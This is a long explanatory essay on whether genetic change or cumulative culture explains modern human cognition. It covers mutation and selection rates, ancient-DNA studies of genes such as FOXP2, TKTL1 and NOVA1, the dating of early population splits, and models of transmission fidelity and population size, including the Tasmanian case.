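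The wait for a specific mutation depends on the assumptions. If only one of the three possible changes at a position would help, the wait is about three times as long as if any of them would. Rarer kinds of mutation take longer still. *Tandem Duplications and the Limits of Natural Selection* estimates that a given gene is duplicated about 1.2 times per billion copies in one species of fruit fly. At that rate, a successful duplication of one particular gene would take about 2 million generations to arise in the human population.

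On the other hand, the effective population size used here may be too low. Karasov, Messer and Petrov (2010), in *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation*, studied how fruit flies evolved resistance to insecticides and inferred that the recent population was at least 100 times larger than standard estimates. Rare population crashes greatly lower those estimates, but new mutations arise among all the flies alive between crashes. If early humans also had larger populations between crashes, say 100,000 breeding adults, the wait would fall to 20,000 generations.

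Selection can also act on variants that are already present, with no wait for a new mutation. By Kimura's formula, a variant that gives a 1% advantage and already makes up 1% of the copies of a gene in the population has a 98% chance of spreading to everyone. *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome* argues that human adaptation has mostly worked this way. *On the Unfounded Enthusiasm for Soft Selective Sweeps III* criticises such claims and notes that the variant must already be fairly common when conditions change. Both sides accept that adaptation can happen this way, but they disagree about how often it has.

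### Could people have spent 250,000 years improving their wiring?

A forum commenter replying to Pope's essay proposed that *Homo sapiens* began with a large but poorly organised brain. At first, the species was only somewhat cleverer than other hominins, much as six-year-olds are cleverer than four-year-olds. Competition among people and with other hominins then improved the brain's wiring between about 300,000 and 50,000 years ago. On this view, one of the first *Homo sapiens* would seem severely limited today even with a modern education. Skulls would show little of this change because the brain had already reached its modern size.

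A difference that large would be at least two standard deviations, and perhaps three. A rise of three standard deviations in 250,000 years, or about 9,300 generations, needs a selection differential of about 0.00065, which is still about 70 times weaker than the median for transcripts. Drift would produce such a rise in only about one case in 190,000, so the hypothesis requires steady selection, though that selection could have been very weak.

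It would have been harder for new mutations alone to produce such a change. With 100 possible mutations, fewer than four would have finished spreading in 9,300 generations, and each would have had to raise ability by about 0.8 standard deviations. With a thousand possible mutations, much smaller effects would have been enough. Nobody knows how many mutations could have improved the brain's wiring.

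Selection would also usually raise ability faster through existing variation than through new mutations. Suppose ability mattered so much that each standard deviation brought 5% more surviving children. A mutation that raised ability by 0.2 standard deviations would then have the 1% advantage assumed above and take about 2,000 generations to spread. But by the breeder's equation, selection on existing differences would raise ability by one standard deviation in only 40 generations. *Polygenic Adaptation to an Environmental Shift* found the same contrast in simulations, where a trait's average adapted quickly but individual variants took thousands of generations to become universal in a population of 10,000. New mutations would therefore matter most if they allowed something that no combination of existing variants could.

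The commenter compares the proposed change to dog breeding, which produced dachshunds in fewer generations. Breeders choose the parents and keep selecting for the same traits, so dog breeding shows how fast a body can change but not whether natural selection favored better brain wiring. Competition between people is a more plausible cause of lasting selection, because the ability needed to outwit rivals rises as the rivals improve. Lande shows that this kind of competition can push a trait beyond the level best for the population.

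The early division of human populations is the biggest difficulty for the hypothesis. If Jakobsson and colleagues have dated the southern African split correctly, nearly all the improvement would have had to happen in both branches. Selection could have produced it by acting on variants both branches had inherited, if similar competition favoured the same abilities in each. A new mutation would have had to arise separately in each branch or spread from one to the other through interbreeding.

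## What genomes show about changes within Homo sapiens

Selection had enough time to improve human brains after the species appeared. To find out whether it did, geneticists compare the DNA of living people with that of Neanderthals, Denisovans and ancient members of our own species. These comparisons are most useful for testing the idea of a late genetic step. If a single mutation completed the modern mind about 50,000 years ago, everyone alive should carry it, and the DNA around it should show signs of its recent spread.

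### Klein's mutation and FOXP2

The archaeologist Richard Klein is the best-known advocate of the late step. In *The Dawn of Human Culture* (2002), written with Blake Edgar, he proposed that a chance mutation about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain and made fully modern language possible. His reasons were mainly archaeological. He argued that people with modern skeletons left no clear art or ornaments for a very long time, and that the makers of such objects then spread across Eurasia and replaced the Neanderthals. Klein thought social and demographic explanations did not account for the timing of the change. Brains had already reached their modern size, so the mutation need not have left any mark on skulls, and only genetics could test the idea.

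For a few years, the gene *FOXP2* looked like a good candidate. A mutation in it causes severe speech and language problems in one family, known as KE. The normal human protein differs from the chimpanzee version at only two amino acids, the units that make up proteins. In 2002, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported a pattern of variation around the gene that suggested a selective sweep within about the last 200,000 years.

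Later evidence supports neither the date nor the sweep. Neanderthals and Denisovans had the same two changes, so the changes probably arose before their ancestors separated from ours. In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger and more varied sample of living people and found no evidence of a recent sweep. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025) accept this correction and conclude that the changes are older than researchers first thought.

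*FOXP2* may still have contributed to language. According to *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language*, mice with the two human amino acids differ from other mice in learning and in some of their brain circuits. The same paper describes a regulatory variant in *FOXP2* that Neanderthals lacked and almost all living people carry. Such a variant can change when or how strongly a gene is active without changing the protein. However, the review *FOXP2* notes that one of the two amino acid changes also arose in some carnivores and bats, and that whales, which learn their calls, have neither. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences* tested 13 common variants in 812 people and found no link with language ability. Damage to the gene can impair speech, but that does not show that a change in it started language.

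### How few protein changes everyone shares

Geneticists can also search the whole genome for differences between modern humans, Neandertals and Denisovans. Zeberg, Jakobsson and Pääbo, in *The genetic changes that shaped Neandertals, Denisovans, and modern humans*, put the split between our ancestors and theirs at about 600,000 years ago. Any mutation that made *Homo sapiens* mentally different from the other two groups probably arose after that date, and nearly everyone should now carry it.

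There are few candidates among the changes that alter proteins. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx (2019), in *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins*, found 42 such changes, in 36 genes, that every living person in their data carried and Neanderthals and Denisovans lacked. Another 605 were common but not universal. Neanderthals had 159 universal changes of their own. The Neanderthal number is probably too high, because geneticists have only a few good Neanderthal genomes, and a variant can look universal in a small sample.

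The human list has the same problem, because most of the genomes in large databases come from people of European descent. When researchers look at more people, or more varied groups, they often find someone who still has the older version.

| Changes that had seemed universal | People checked | Changes that turned out to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 25 living Khoe-San | 24 |
| 106 | 7 ancient southern Africans | 13 |
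| 37 | About 453,000 British volunteers | 17 |

The first two rows come from Jakobsson and colleagues. The Khoe-San are the indigenous peoples of southern Africa. The last row comes from Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, who searched the UK Biobank, a large store of genetic and medical data. People of African or East Asian ancestry made up less than 2% of their sample but a large share of the carriers. The older versions may have survived in some populations all along, returned through interbreeding with Neanderthals, or arisen again by mutation.

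Jakobsson and colleagues looked for patterns in the 79 genes with protein changes that all the *Homo sapiens* in their study shared, including the ancient southern Africans. The clearest pattern was in kidney function, perhaps because people needed to retain water. The changes that seem universal are not mainly changes to the brain. Science News' *Ancient southern Africans took genetic evolution in a new direction* reports that the shared changes spread in Africa more than 300,000 years ago.

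However, Kuhlwilm and Boeckx also found thousands of differences in DNA that may regulate genes, and researchers have tested few of them. A short list of protein changes therefore does not prove that the brains were alike, though it does make it harder to find one decisive mutation. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest that many different combinations of variants can produce a fully modern person. Zeberg and colleagues also think the best genetic description of modern humans is a combination of features, perhaps none of them universal.

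### What the TKTL1 and NOVA1 experiments found

Two of the nearly universal protein changes have attracted attention. The first is in *TKTL1*, a gene on the X chromosome. In 2022, Pinson and colleagues compared the modern and Neanderthal versions in laboratory animals and in brain organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The modern version produced more neurons and more basal radial glia, the cells that generate many of the neurons in the outer brain. When the team disrupted the gene in human fetal brain tissue, the number of basal radial glia fell. The researchers suggested that the modern version helped enlarge the frontal lobe.

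Pinson and colleagues used data in which 99.97% of people seemed to have the modern version. But Jakobsson and colleagues report that the older version makes up 32% of the copies in living Khoe-San and 27% in seven ancient southern Africans. A variant that so many people lack cannot be necessary for modern thought, and Jakobsson's team calls the earlier claim a false positive.

Molz and colleagues found 62 people in the UK Biobank with the older version. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and most of their frontal lobe measurements fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people with the modern version. The researchers also compared the education of 30 carriers with that of 600 other people. Nine of the 30 were men, who have only one X chromosome and so no modern copy to compensate, and four of those nine had degrees. These samples are too small to rule out a modest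 effect, but the experiments had led researchers to expect a large one.

The second change is in *NOVA1*, which helps control how neurons process RNA, the working copies of genes. Tajima and colleagues found the older version in only six of 650,058 human sequences. Some researchers had put it into human organoids and reported changes in the tissue's form and electrical activity. Another group, using different stem cells, did not find these effects.

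Tajima and colleagues instead gave mice the human version. The mice developed normally, and the protein attached to RNA as strongly as before, but their brain cells cut and joined RNA differently in 720 cases. The affected genes included four of the 22 that researchers associate with animal calls, while chance would produce fewer than one on average.

The team then recorded the mice's ultrasonic calls. When left alone, pups with the human version did not call significantly less often than ordinary pups, but more of their calls with jumps in pitch were in the higher range. Adult males with the human version made more variable high-pitched calls when they courted females. The differences had no obvious effect on other mice. When the researchers played recordings of both kinds of pup from opposite ends of a box, mothers showed no preference. The modified mice did no better than ordinary mice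 in a test of spatial memory.

The paper argues that the *NOVA1* change spread through early *Homo sapiens* in a selective sweep. One test gave a p-value of 0.046, which the researchers call only suggestive because they had tried several tests. Another estimated the mutation's advantage at 0.08%, with a p-value of 0.019. Even if that estimate is right, the mutation spread gradually. A mutation with that advantage would take about 24,000 generations to spread through 10,000 breeding adults by the simple formula in the previous section, or about 8,000 by the version that includes chance. Both figures amount to more than 200,000 years.

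### Why these effects do not show better reasoning

Several steps separate a change in cells from a change in human reasoning, and experiments on mice or organoids test only the first few. An organoid resembles part of an early fetal brain, but it lacks many of the brain's cell types and connections, receives no sensory input and does not develop through childhood. If one version of a gene produces fewer neurons at this early stage, later development may make up the difference. Molz and colleagues mention this as one possible reason why carriers of the older *TKTL1* seem normal.

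Researchers can study a whole brain and behaviour in mice, but a human variant may act differently among mouse genes. Mice also make most of their calls without learning them, whereas children learn words from other people. A higher-pitched squeak in these mice is therefore weak evidence about speech, and even weaker evidence about planning or mathematics. Direct evidence would require comparing the speech of people with each version of *NOVA1*, but almost nobody has the older version, and the UK Biobank does not record speech or language ability.

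We also can't infer what a small change to a gene does from what happens when the gene fails. Mice without *NOVA1* die soon after birth, and one person with a missing copy learned to speak late. These cases show that brains need the gene, but not that swapping one amino acid for a similar one made anyone more intelligent.

### The early-split argument

The best genetic argument against a late step is the one that Longrich makes from shared ancestry, which doesn't require anyone to know which genes matter. It has three premises:

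1. The oldest divisions between living peoples go back well over 100,000 years.
2. Every people has language, and healthy children from any of them can learn the language and skills of whatever culture they grow up in.
3. An ability this complex is much more likely to have come from common ancestors than to have evolved separately in each population.

If all three are true, the ability is older than the divisions, and so much older than 50,000 years.

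Miyagawa and colleagues (2025) applied this argument to language in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*. They collected 15 published estimates of when the ancestors of the Khoe-San separated from everyone else. The median was 136,000 years ago for the nine estimates from whole genomes, 110,000 for the three from mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, and 138,000 for the three from the Y chromosome, which men inherit from their fathers. They conclude that the capacity for language existed by 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. This is the latest plausible date, and language could be much older.

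Taking the median of many studies does not remove errors they share, such as a wrong mutation rate. Miyagawa and colleagues also dismiss an earlier estimate of 300,000 years as "clearly implausible", but nine months later Jakobsson and colleagues published a similar one, of 310,000 to 240,000 years. Their estimate has the advantage of using seven high-quality ancient genomes, mostly from people who lived before the migrations of the last 1,300 years. Interbreeding since then has made living southern Africans more similar to other people, which can make the separation look more recent. If the older date is right, the argument becomes stronger, and the capacity for language goes back almost to the first fossils of the species.

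There is little reason to doubt the second premise. Children who move between continents as infants grow up speaking the language around them, and people whose grandparents were foragers have become doctors and engineers. The argument depends only on a shared ability to learn language, not on a single original language. Miyagawa told MIT News that all languages are related, but that is much harder to prove, because words change too much for linguists to trace families back more than about 10,000 years.

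### Could the ability have spread or evolved later?

The third premise is the most open to challenge, because a late mutation could have reached every population through interbreeding. Southern Africa is the best place to test this, because its people were so isolated. In 25 living Khoe-San with relatively little recent mixture, about 79% of ancestry still comes from the ancient southern African population. If the crucial mutation had arrived with newcomers 1,300 years ago, at a starting frequency of 21%, it would have had about 48 generations to become nearly universal. Each copy would have had to give its carrier about 12% more surviving children, twelve times the advantage in the previous section's examples. Two people who lived in the region within the last 600 years also show no sign of outside ancestry, and nobody doubts that they had language.

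A few earlier migrants are harder to rule out. If they brought 50 copies of a mutation with a 1% advantage into a population of 10,000, there would be a 64% chance that at least one copy spread to everyone, and the migrants would leave almost no trace in the rest of the genome. But such a mutation would take about 54,000 years to spread even within one population, so if it arose 50,000 years ago, it would still be spreading in its homeland. With a 5% advantage, it would take about 11,000 years.

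A mutation that spreads this quickly carries the neighbouring DNA with it, so everyone inherits that stretch of the chromosome from one recent ancestor. The geneticist David Reich and his colleagues searched for such stretches, as he describes in *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018). Apart from mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome, they found no part of the genome where all living people share an ancestor more recent than about 320,000 years ago. This is the most direct evidence against Klein's mutation, though dates for short stretches of DNA are uncertain.

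A more serious alternative is that selection acted in parallel on variants that all the populations had inherited. The early-split argument does not rule this out, because it shows only that the common ancestors had some capacity for language and complex learning, not that they had as much as people have now. But parallel selection would have had to produce much the same abilities in populations with very different ways of life. The more alike their descendants are in what they can learn, the more of that ability the common ancestors probably had.

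The argument also doesn't settle whether language began gradually or suddenly, and Miyagawa and colleagues say their dates fit both. They suggest that language triggered the spread of modern behaviour about 100,000 years ago, but they have little evidence for this beyond the order of events. If the older date for the split is right, people could already speak at least 140,000 years before that spread, and something else must explain the delay.

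### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA allows a more direct test of whether human genes kept changing, because researchers can track how common a variant was over time. The largest study so far, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), covers 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. An earlier version, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA* (Akbari, Barton and colleagues, 2024), included 8,433 ancient people.

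Variants often become common for reasons other than selection. If migrants replace half of a population, thousands of frequencies change at once. The team therefore asked whether the date at which people lived helps to predict how common a variant was, after taking account of how closely everyone in the sample was related. For each of 9.7 million variants, they fitted this model:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + s × t + g

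Here p is the variant's frequency, a is a constant, t is time in units of two generations, g accounts for relatedness, and s is the strength of selection. If s is zero, the variant shows no steady trend beyond what ancestry and chance explain.

Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99%, and they estimate there are more than 3,800 in all. The median strength of selection among the 479 was 0.86%, enough to raise a variant's frequency from 10% to about 33% in 10,000 years. Selection sometimes changed direction. One variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%. The strongest effects were concentrated in genes for immunity and blood, and the team found no such concentration in genes for mental traits. Selection in a consistent direction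 accounts for only about 2% of all the changes in frequency.

Selection on mental traits could still have acted through many tiny changes. To look for these, the researchers used polygenic scores, which add up the variants a person carries, weighting each by how strongly it predicts a trait in people today. The table gives the estimated change in the average score over 10,000 years, in standard deviations.

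| Trait that the score predicts today | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Intelligence test results | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat | −1.04 |

The first three scores changed mostly before about 2,000 years ago. These changes depend on so many variants that the researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions of the genome before the signals disappeared.

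A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in about 370 generations is 20 times the pace the previous section considered for ability. If the score had risen that fast since the species appeared, it would have gone up by about 20 standard deviations, so this selection must be recent, intermittent or both. Akbari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about selection in general. If selection had been this strong and steady for tens of thousands of years, populations would differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at very few. Akbari and colleagues suggest that selection changed direction over time, and that farming and denser settlement may have made it stronger.

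### Why the scores do not measure ability in the past

Ancestry can produce a false trend in a score. When the researchers tested the score for height without correcting for ancestry, they found an apparently overwhelming change over time, but no significant trend remained after the correction. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* also attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europe to ancestry from the Eurasian steppe rather than selection. A score for schooling could mislead in the same way if groups with different frequencies of the relevant variants moved and mixed.

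Akbari and colleagues checked this in two ways. They recalculated the schooling score with weights from studies of East Asians, whose population history is largely separate, and still found a clear rise. They also used weights from studies of families. Relatives such as siblings share their ancestry and usually their home, but each child inherits variants by chance, so comparing them removes much of the effect of background. The score still rose, but the support was weaker (p-values between 0.015 and 0.029), partly because the family studies are smaller. Together, the checks make it likely that selection moved many of these variants in the same direction.

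We cannot tell from that what selection favoured. Exams and salaries did not exist for most of the period, and the researchers could not tell whether the schooling signal came from learning ability or from other traits that help people stay in school. They found no change in a score for brain volume. Many of the variants that predict more schooling today also predict a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on how bodies store fat and raised the schooling score as a side effect.

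The environment also affects which variants enter a score. In a country without glasses, variants that cause poor eyesight would predict bad exam results even though they don't affect reasoning. Parents' genes can also affect their children's schooling through the home the parents provide. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* adds that genetic studies of intelligence measure performance in a Western education system. The same variants could have had different effects, or none, among early farmers.

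Even taken at face value, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the intelligence score would predict a much smaller rise in test results. If the score accounts for 10% of the differences in test results within a population, a correlation of about 0.32, the predicted rise is about 0.23 standard deviations, or 3.5 IQ points. By comparison, average results in many countries rose by about 3 points per decade during much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

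The scores also can't be used to rank populations. The study measured change over time within one region and did not compare that region with others. Reich, who led it, told The Debrief that it is still unknown how far East Asia, East Africa or the Americas would show similar patterns. A score with weights from Europeans also works less well in other populations, because the variants it uses are often only markers for nearby DNA that has the real effect, and the two don't always occur together elsewhere. It also leaves out variants that Europeans lack. In seven ancient southern Africans, Jakobsson and colleagues found 20,956 variable sites where *Homo sapiens* has evolved a protein-altering change. About half of those changes were absent from a comparison group of 208 people from 26 present-day populations, and a European score would give them no weight.

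The timing also makes these changes an unlikely explanation for the growth of human repertoires. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* notes that people in different parts of the world developed farming and cities independently during the last 10,000 years. A genetic trend in West Eurasia cannot have been necessary for farming in Mexico or New Guinea.

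## How culture accumulates, and what makes it speed up

If neither larger brains nor genetic trends explain farming, writing or science, people must have developed them mainly by building on what earlier generations knew. For Pope's account to be right, some gradual change must have been enough to make that process speed up sharply.

### How a population gains and loses skills

A population's repertoire of skills grows when someone invents a skill, improves an old one or combines two into something new. It shrinks when the last person who has a skill dies without passing it on. Each generation therefore has to learn the whole repertoire from the one before just to keep it.

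Transmission fidelity, written *p* here, is the probability that a learner acquires a skill correctly from someone else. Suppose that each person who has a skill teaches it to one learner. The chance that it reaches the first learner is *p*, the chance that it reaches the next is *p* × *p*, and so on. Counting the inventor, the average number of people who ever have the skill is:

1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

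Suppose a skill passes along a chain of people, each learning it from the one before. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying it correctly, an average of 10 people will hold the skill before it is lost, counting the first. At 95% the average is 20, and at 99% it is 100. Halving the failure rate doubles the life of the skill, which gives people more chances to improve it or combine it with something else.

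Combination matters because one invention makes others possible. Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, gives the example of cordage. Once people could make cord for snares, they could also use it for bows, nets, bags, fitted clothes and shelters. The stone adze of West Papua combines a shaped stone head, a polished shaft, glue, bindings and a piece of softer wood that absorbs the shock of each blow. Probably nobody invented all these parts at once, but the bindings could have come from boats or nets.

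The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of skills. Ten skills make 45 pairs, 20 make 190 and 100 make 4,950. Most pairs are useless, but if a fixed share of them works, doubling the number of skills roughly quadruples the number of useful pairs.

### How a small change in fidelity can start growth

A simple model shows how invention and copying interact. Suppose, as an invented example, that each generation creates new skills equal to 6% of its parents' repertoire. If the parents had K skills, their children's generation has:

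(p + 0.06) × K

At 94% fidelity, the new skills exactly replace the lost ones. The table shows what happens above and below that level over 400 generations, about the time since farming began.

| Fidelity | Change per generation | Skills after 400 generations, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | −1% | 18 |
| 93.5% | −0.5% | 135 |
| 94% | None | 1,000 |
| 94.5% | +0.5% | 7,350 |
| 95% | +1% | 53,500 |

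Raising fidelity from 93% to 95% makes the final repertoire about 3,000 times larger. At 93% the repertoire shrinks to about 1/55 of its original size, and at 95% it grows almost 55-fold.

A real repertoire would not shrink to nothing, because people can reinvent simple skills. Suppose they reinvent 10 in every generation. If fidelity p is below 94%, the repertoire then settles at 10/(0.94 − p) skills, which is 71 at 80% fidelity, 250 at 90% and 1,000 at 93%. Raising fidelity from 80% to 90% therefore adds only about 180 skills, whereas raising it above 94% lets the repertoire in the model grow without limit.

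Now suppose fidelity rises at a constant rate from 93% to 95% over 10,000 generations, slightly less time than *Homo sapiens* has existed. The repertoire grows from 1,000 skills to about 8,900 by generation 5,000, 44,000 by generation 6,000 and 965,000 by generation 7,000. Anyone who could see only the skills would probably look for a special cause near the middle of the period, even though fidelity rose steadily throughout.

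Pope's first two claims can therefore both be true. Brains could have become better at learning from others for millions of years with little lasting effect, until one more improvement, no larger than the earlier ones, let the repertoire keep growing. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that smooth improvement could have been enough to start that growth.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, found a similar threshold in a more detailed simulation. Each simulated group began with two of the 10 basic skills that could be invented from scratch. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented a basic skill, combined two skills, modified one or lost one. Groups tended to lose the least useful skills first. The researchers varied the probabilities of these four events and ran each set of probabilities 10 times.

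Culture accumulated only when losses made up no more than half of the events, and its complexity rose sharply between loss rates of 0.5 and 0.4. The loss rate alone explained 75% of the variation in a combined measure of the skills' number, complexity and usefulness. The combination rate alone explained 30%, and the modification rate alone 10%. The rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

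The threshold at one half follows largely from the model's design. If each event adds or removes one skill, the repertoire grows whenever gains outnumber losses. A lower loss rate also meant more creation, because the probabilities had to add up to 1. When Lewis and Laland let the rates vary independently, loss still mattered most. But modification then had a larger effect than combination, so the ranking of the creative processes is less certain.

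Two of their examples show why low losses are not always enough. Both have a loss rate of 0.4. When invention from scratch has a probability of 0.3, and combination and modification together also have 0.3, the number of skills levels off. When invention from scratch has a probability of 0.1 and the other two together have 0.5, the number grows exponentially. The difference probably arises because a group soon has all 10 basic skills, after which only combination and modification can replace what it loses.

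Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity and noted that nobody had measured the typical fidelity of social learning in any species. Researchers therefore can't tell from these models when hominins crossed a threshold, or whether there was only one.

### What the simple models leave out

Some skills are much easier to learn than others. Learners might copy a way of cracking nuts correctly 99% of the time and a way of building a boat only 60% of the time. As learning improved, simple skills would be passed on reliably first and difficult ones much later, so the repertoire could grow more gradually than in a model where all skills are copied equally accurately.

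The models also treat fidelity as a property of learners, although culture can improve it. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists ways this happens, including simpler steps, general principles that help learners work out the rest, and better teaching. In many hunter-gatherer societies, adults teach by letting children watch, sometimes slowing their own movements down. Many herding societies use more explicit instruction, and compulsory schooling followed the Industrial Revolution. Better teaching preserves more skills, and a larger repertoire gives people more reason to teach well. That feedback could carry a population past a threshold without any change in the brain.

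Sterelny objects to the emphasis on exact copying. A knapper can't follow a fixed recipe, because every stone has a different shape and fractures differently. Tracking an animal is even harder to imitate, since most of the work is interpreting what the tracker sees. Children learn such skills by practising in a setting that adults have made safe and full of useful tools, examples and words. If a language has different names for two similar plants, for instance, a child who hears them learns that there is a difference to look for. Sterelny also points out that an observant person could discover almost any single fact that foragers know about plants, but not all the hundreds or thousands they know. Faster learning can therefore enlarge a repertoire even if no individual skill becomes too complex to reinvent.

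Truskanov and Prat add in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that precise copying can fail when conditions vary, and that learners who combine observation with trial and error may preserve a skill more reliably. A threshold is still possible despite these objections, as long as *p* means the chance that a learner acquires a skill by any means. But the objections make it less likely that one new mental ability, such as precise imitation, explains the whole change.

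### Whether selection would improve learning from others

A threshold supports Pope's account only if something raised fidelity towards it. Natural selection favours better learners when they have more surviving children, whether or not their learning will help the group accumulate skills a thousand generations later.

Two sets of models suggest this is difficult. In *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020), high-fidelity learning evolves when learning alone is demanding and infrequent, and it is more robust when skills are simple and problems are easy. The simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* let brain size and ways of learning evolve together. When most individuals already learned from others, large brains and heavy reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 85%, but fidelity had to be close to 100% when most individuals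 learned alone. The researchers acknowledge deliberately making conditions hard for social learning, which may exaggerate the result.

The difference between the two starting points matters more than the exact percentages. Learning from others helps little when they know nothing worth copying, and the more a population already learns this way, the easier the next improvement becomes. A lineage with some traditions of its own could therefore improve gradually, while one without them might not, even with capable brains. This also means that selection can favour better learning before culture accumulates without limit. In the example with 10 reinvented skills, a population with 90% fidelity keeps more than three times as many skills as one with 80%.

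### Whether culture is 100,000 times as fast as genes

Pope estimates culture's speed by assuming that the brain makes two updates a second for 20 years and that culture keeps one in 10,000 of them. That leaves about 126,000 updates for each generation of selection, which he rounds to 100,000. He thinks the estimate is conservative because the brain probably learns by a better method than selection, so each update should also achieve more.

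The estimate fails if we take its units literally. One generation of culture would equal 126,000 generations of selection, or 2.5 million years, so three generations, or 60 years, would match all the genetic evolution since our line split from the chimpanzee line. Hominins were probably accumulating culture by about 600,000 years ago, but no change of that size followed within a lifetime, or even within the next 10,000 generations.

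Most brain updates go into skills that every child must learn anew, such as walking and recognising faces. Pope allows for this by discarding 9,999 parts in 10,000, but that figure is a guess. In one generation, selection can slightly change the frequency of thousands of genetic variants at once.

The result also depends on what counts as an update. If we count one useful lesson a day instead of two updates a second, a person learns 7,300 lessons in 20 years. If one in 10,000 of those is kept, less than one lesson survives per generation, and culture no longer appears faster than genes. Both answers are calculated from assumptions, whereas Perreault's figure of about 50 times is a measurement.

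Pope's argument depends only on the weaker claim that culture can change much faster than genes, and the last few generations leave no doubt that it can. But the speed of learning sets at most an upper limit on how fast a repertoire can grow. Repertoires can also stay the same for thousands of years, or shrink.

### The Tasmanian case

The number of people who learn from each other may affect whether a group's repertoire of skills grows or shrinks. If many people try to learn a skill, at least one is likely to get it right. For example, if four people each independently have a 50% chance of copying it correctly, all four will fail only about 6% of the time.

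The best-known example is Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more (Henrich 2004, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*). At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. Henrich thinks Tasmanians probably also lost fitted cold-weather clothing, and perhaps nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

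He explains these losses with a model in which every learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better by luck or experiment. The average change in skill per generation is:

−α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

A larger population is more likely to include someone who beats the previous best, and everyone in the next generation can then copy that person. The skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical learner falls short, and β is how much learners differ from each other.

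The table gives two invented skills with β set to 1.

| Typical shortfall, α | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners | Learners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (easier skill) | +2.9 | +1.5 | About 230 |
| 8 (harder skill) | +0.9 | −0.5 | About 1,700 |

When the population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the harder skill starts to decline while the easier one keeps improving. Henrich argues that this fits Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. He estimates that about 800 people there could have learned any given craft from each other.

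Others have suggested that Tasmanians chose to give up things they no longer needed. Henrich replies by comparing them with foragers in Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate and hunted similar animals. The Fuegians made sewn capes, fishing nets and several kinds of barbed spear. Making their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. They outnumbered the Tasmanians by at least two to one and had regular contact with larger groups to the north.

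In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute most of the Tasmanian evidence. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians definitely stopped making, and that these were easy to make, since people only had to break a long bone and rub the end against something rough. Later Tasmanians made harder things, including woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and they learned a rich body of songs, dances and stories. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes crude rafts that swimmers often had to pull.

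If people used the bone points to sew warm clothing, as Henrich suggests, the sewing may have been the difficult skill. But skins and thread rarely survive, so archaeologists can't show that earlier Tasmanians had such clothing. Like the end of the Still Bay tradition, the Tasmanian case suggests that people can give up a technique without any change in their brains, but it is weak evidence that population size was the reason.

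### Other tests of population size

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009) applied a revised version of Henrich's model to the early spread of ornaments, complex tools and art. In their version, children first learn from a parent and may then copy someone more skilled. They used genetic data to estimate when each region became as densely populated as Europe was at the start of its Upper Palaeolithic, and compared each date with the first signs of complex culture in that region. If they are right, the simple answer to the sapient paradox is that people were capable of complex culture long before their populations were dense enough to support it.

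Vaesen and colleagues reply that the model predicts growth whenever a population increases, not only at the density Europe had reached. They also cite newer genetic estimates that African populations shrank between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, while complex culture was appearing, and that Europe's population was unusually small at the start of its Upper Palaeolithic.

They also object to how people learn in these models. In Vaesen's simulations, population size has no effect on skill if people copy only their parents or only the most common behaviour. If people copy at random, population size affects skill only within a certain range.

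In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues answer that people rarely learn in only one of these ways. Aka foragers in central Africa learn first from their parents and later from great hunters and respected shamans. Henrich's original paper had included a version in which people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents. The skill then changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed for it to improve stays the same. This version assumes that children who copy a parent lose no skill on average, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on everyone copying the best person.

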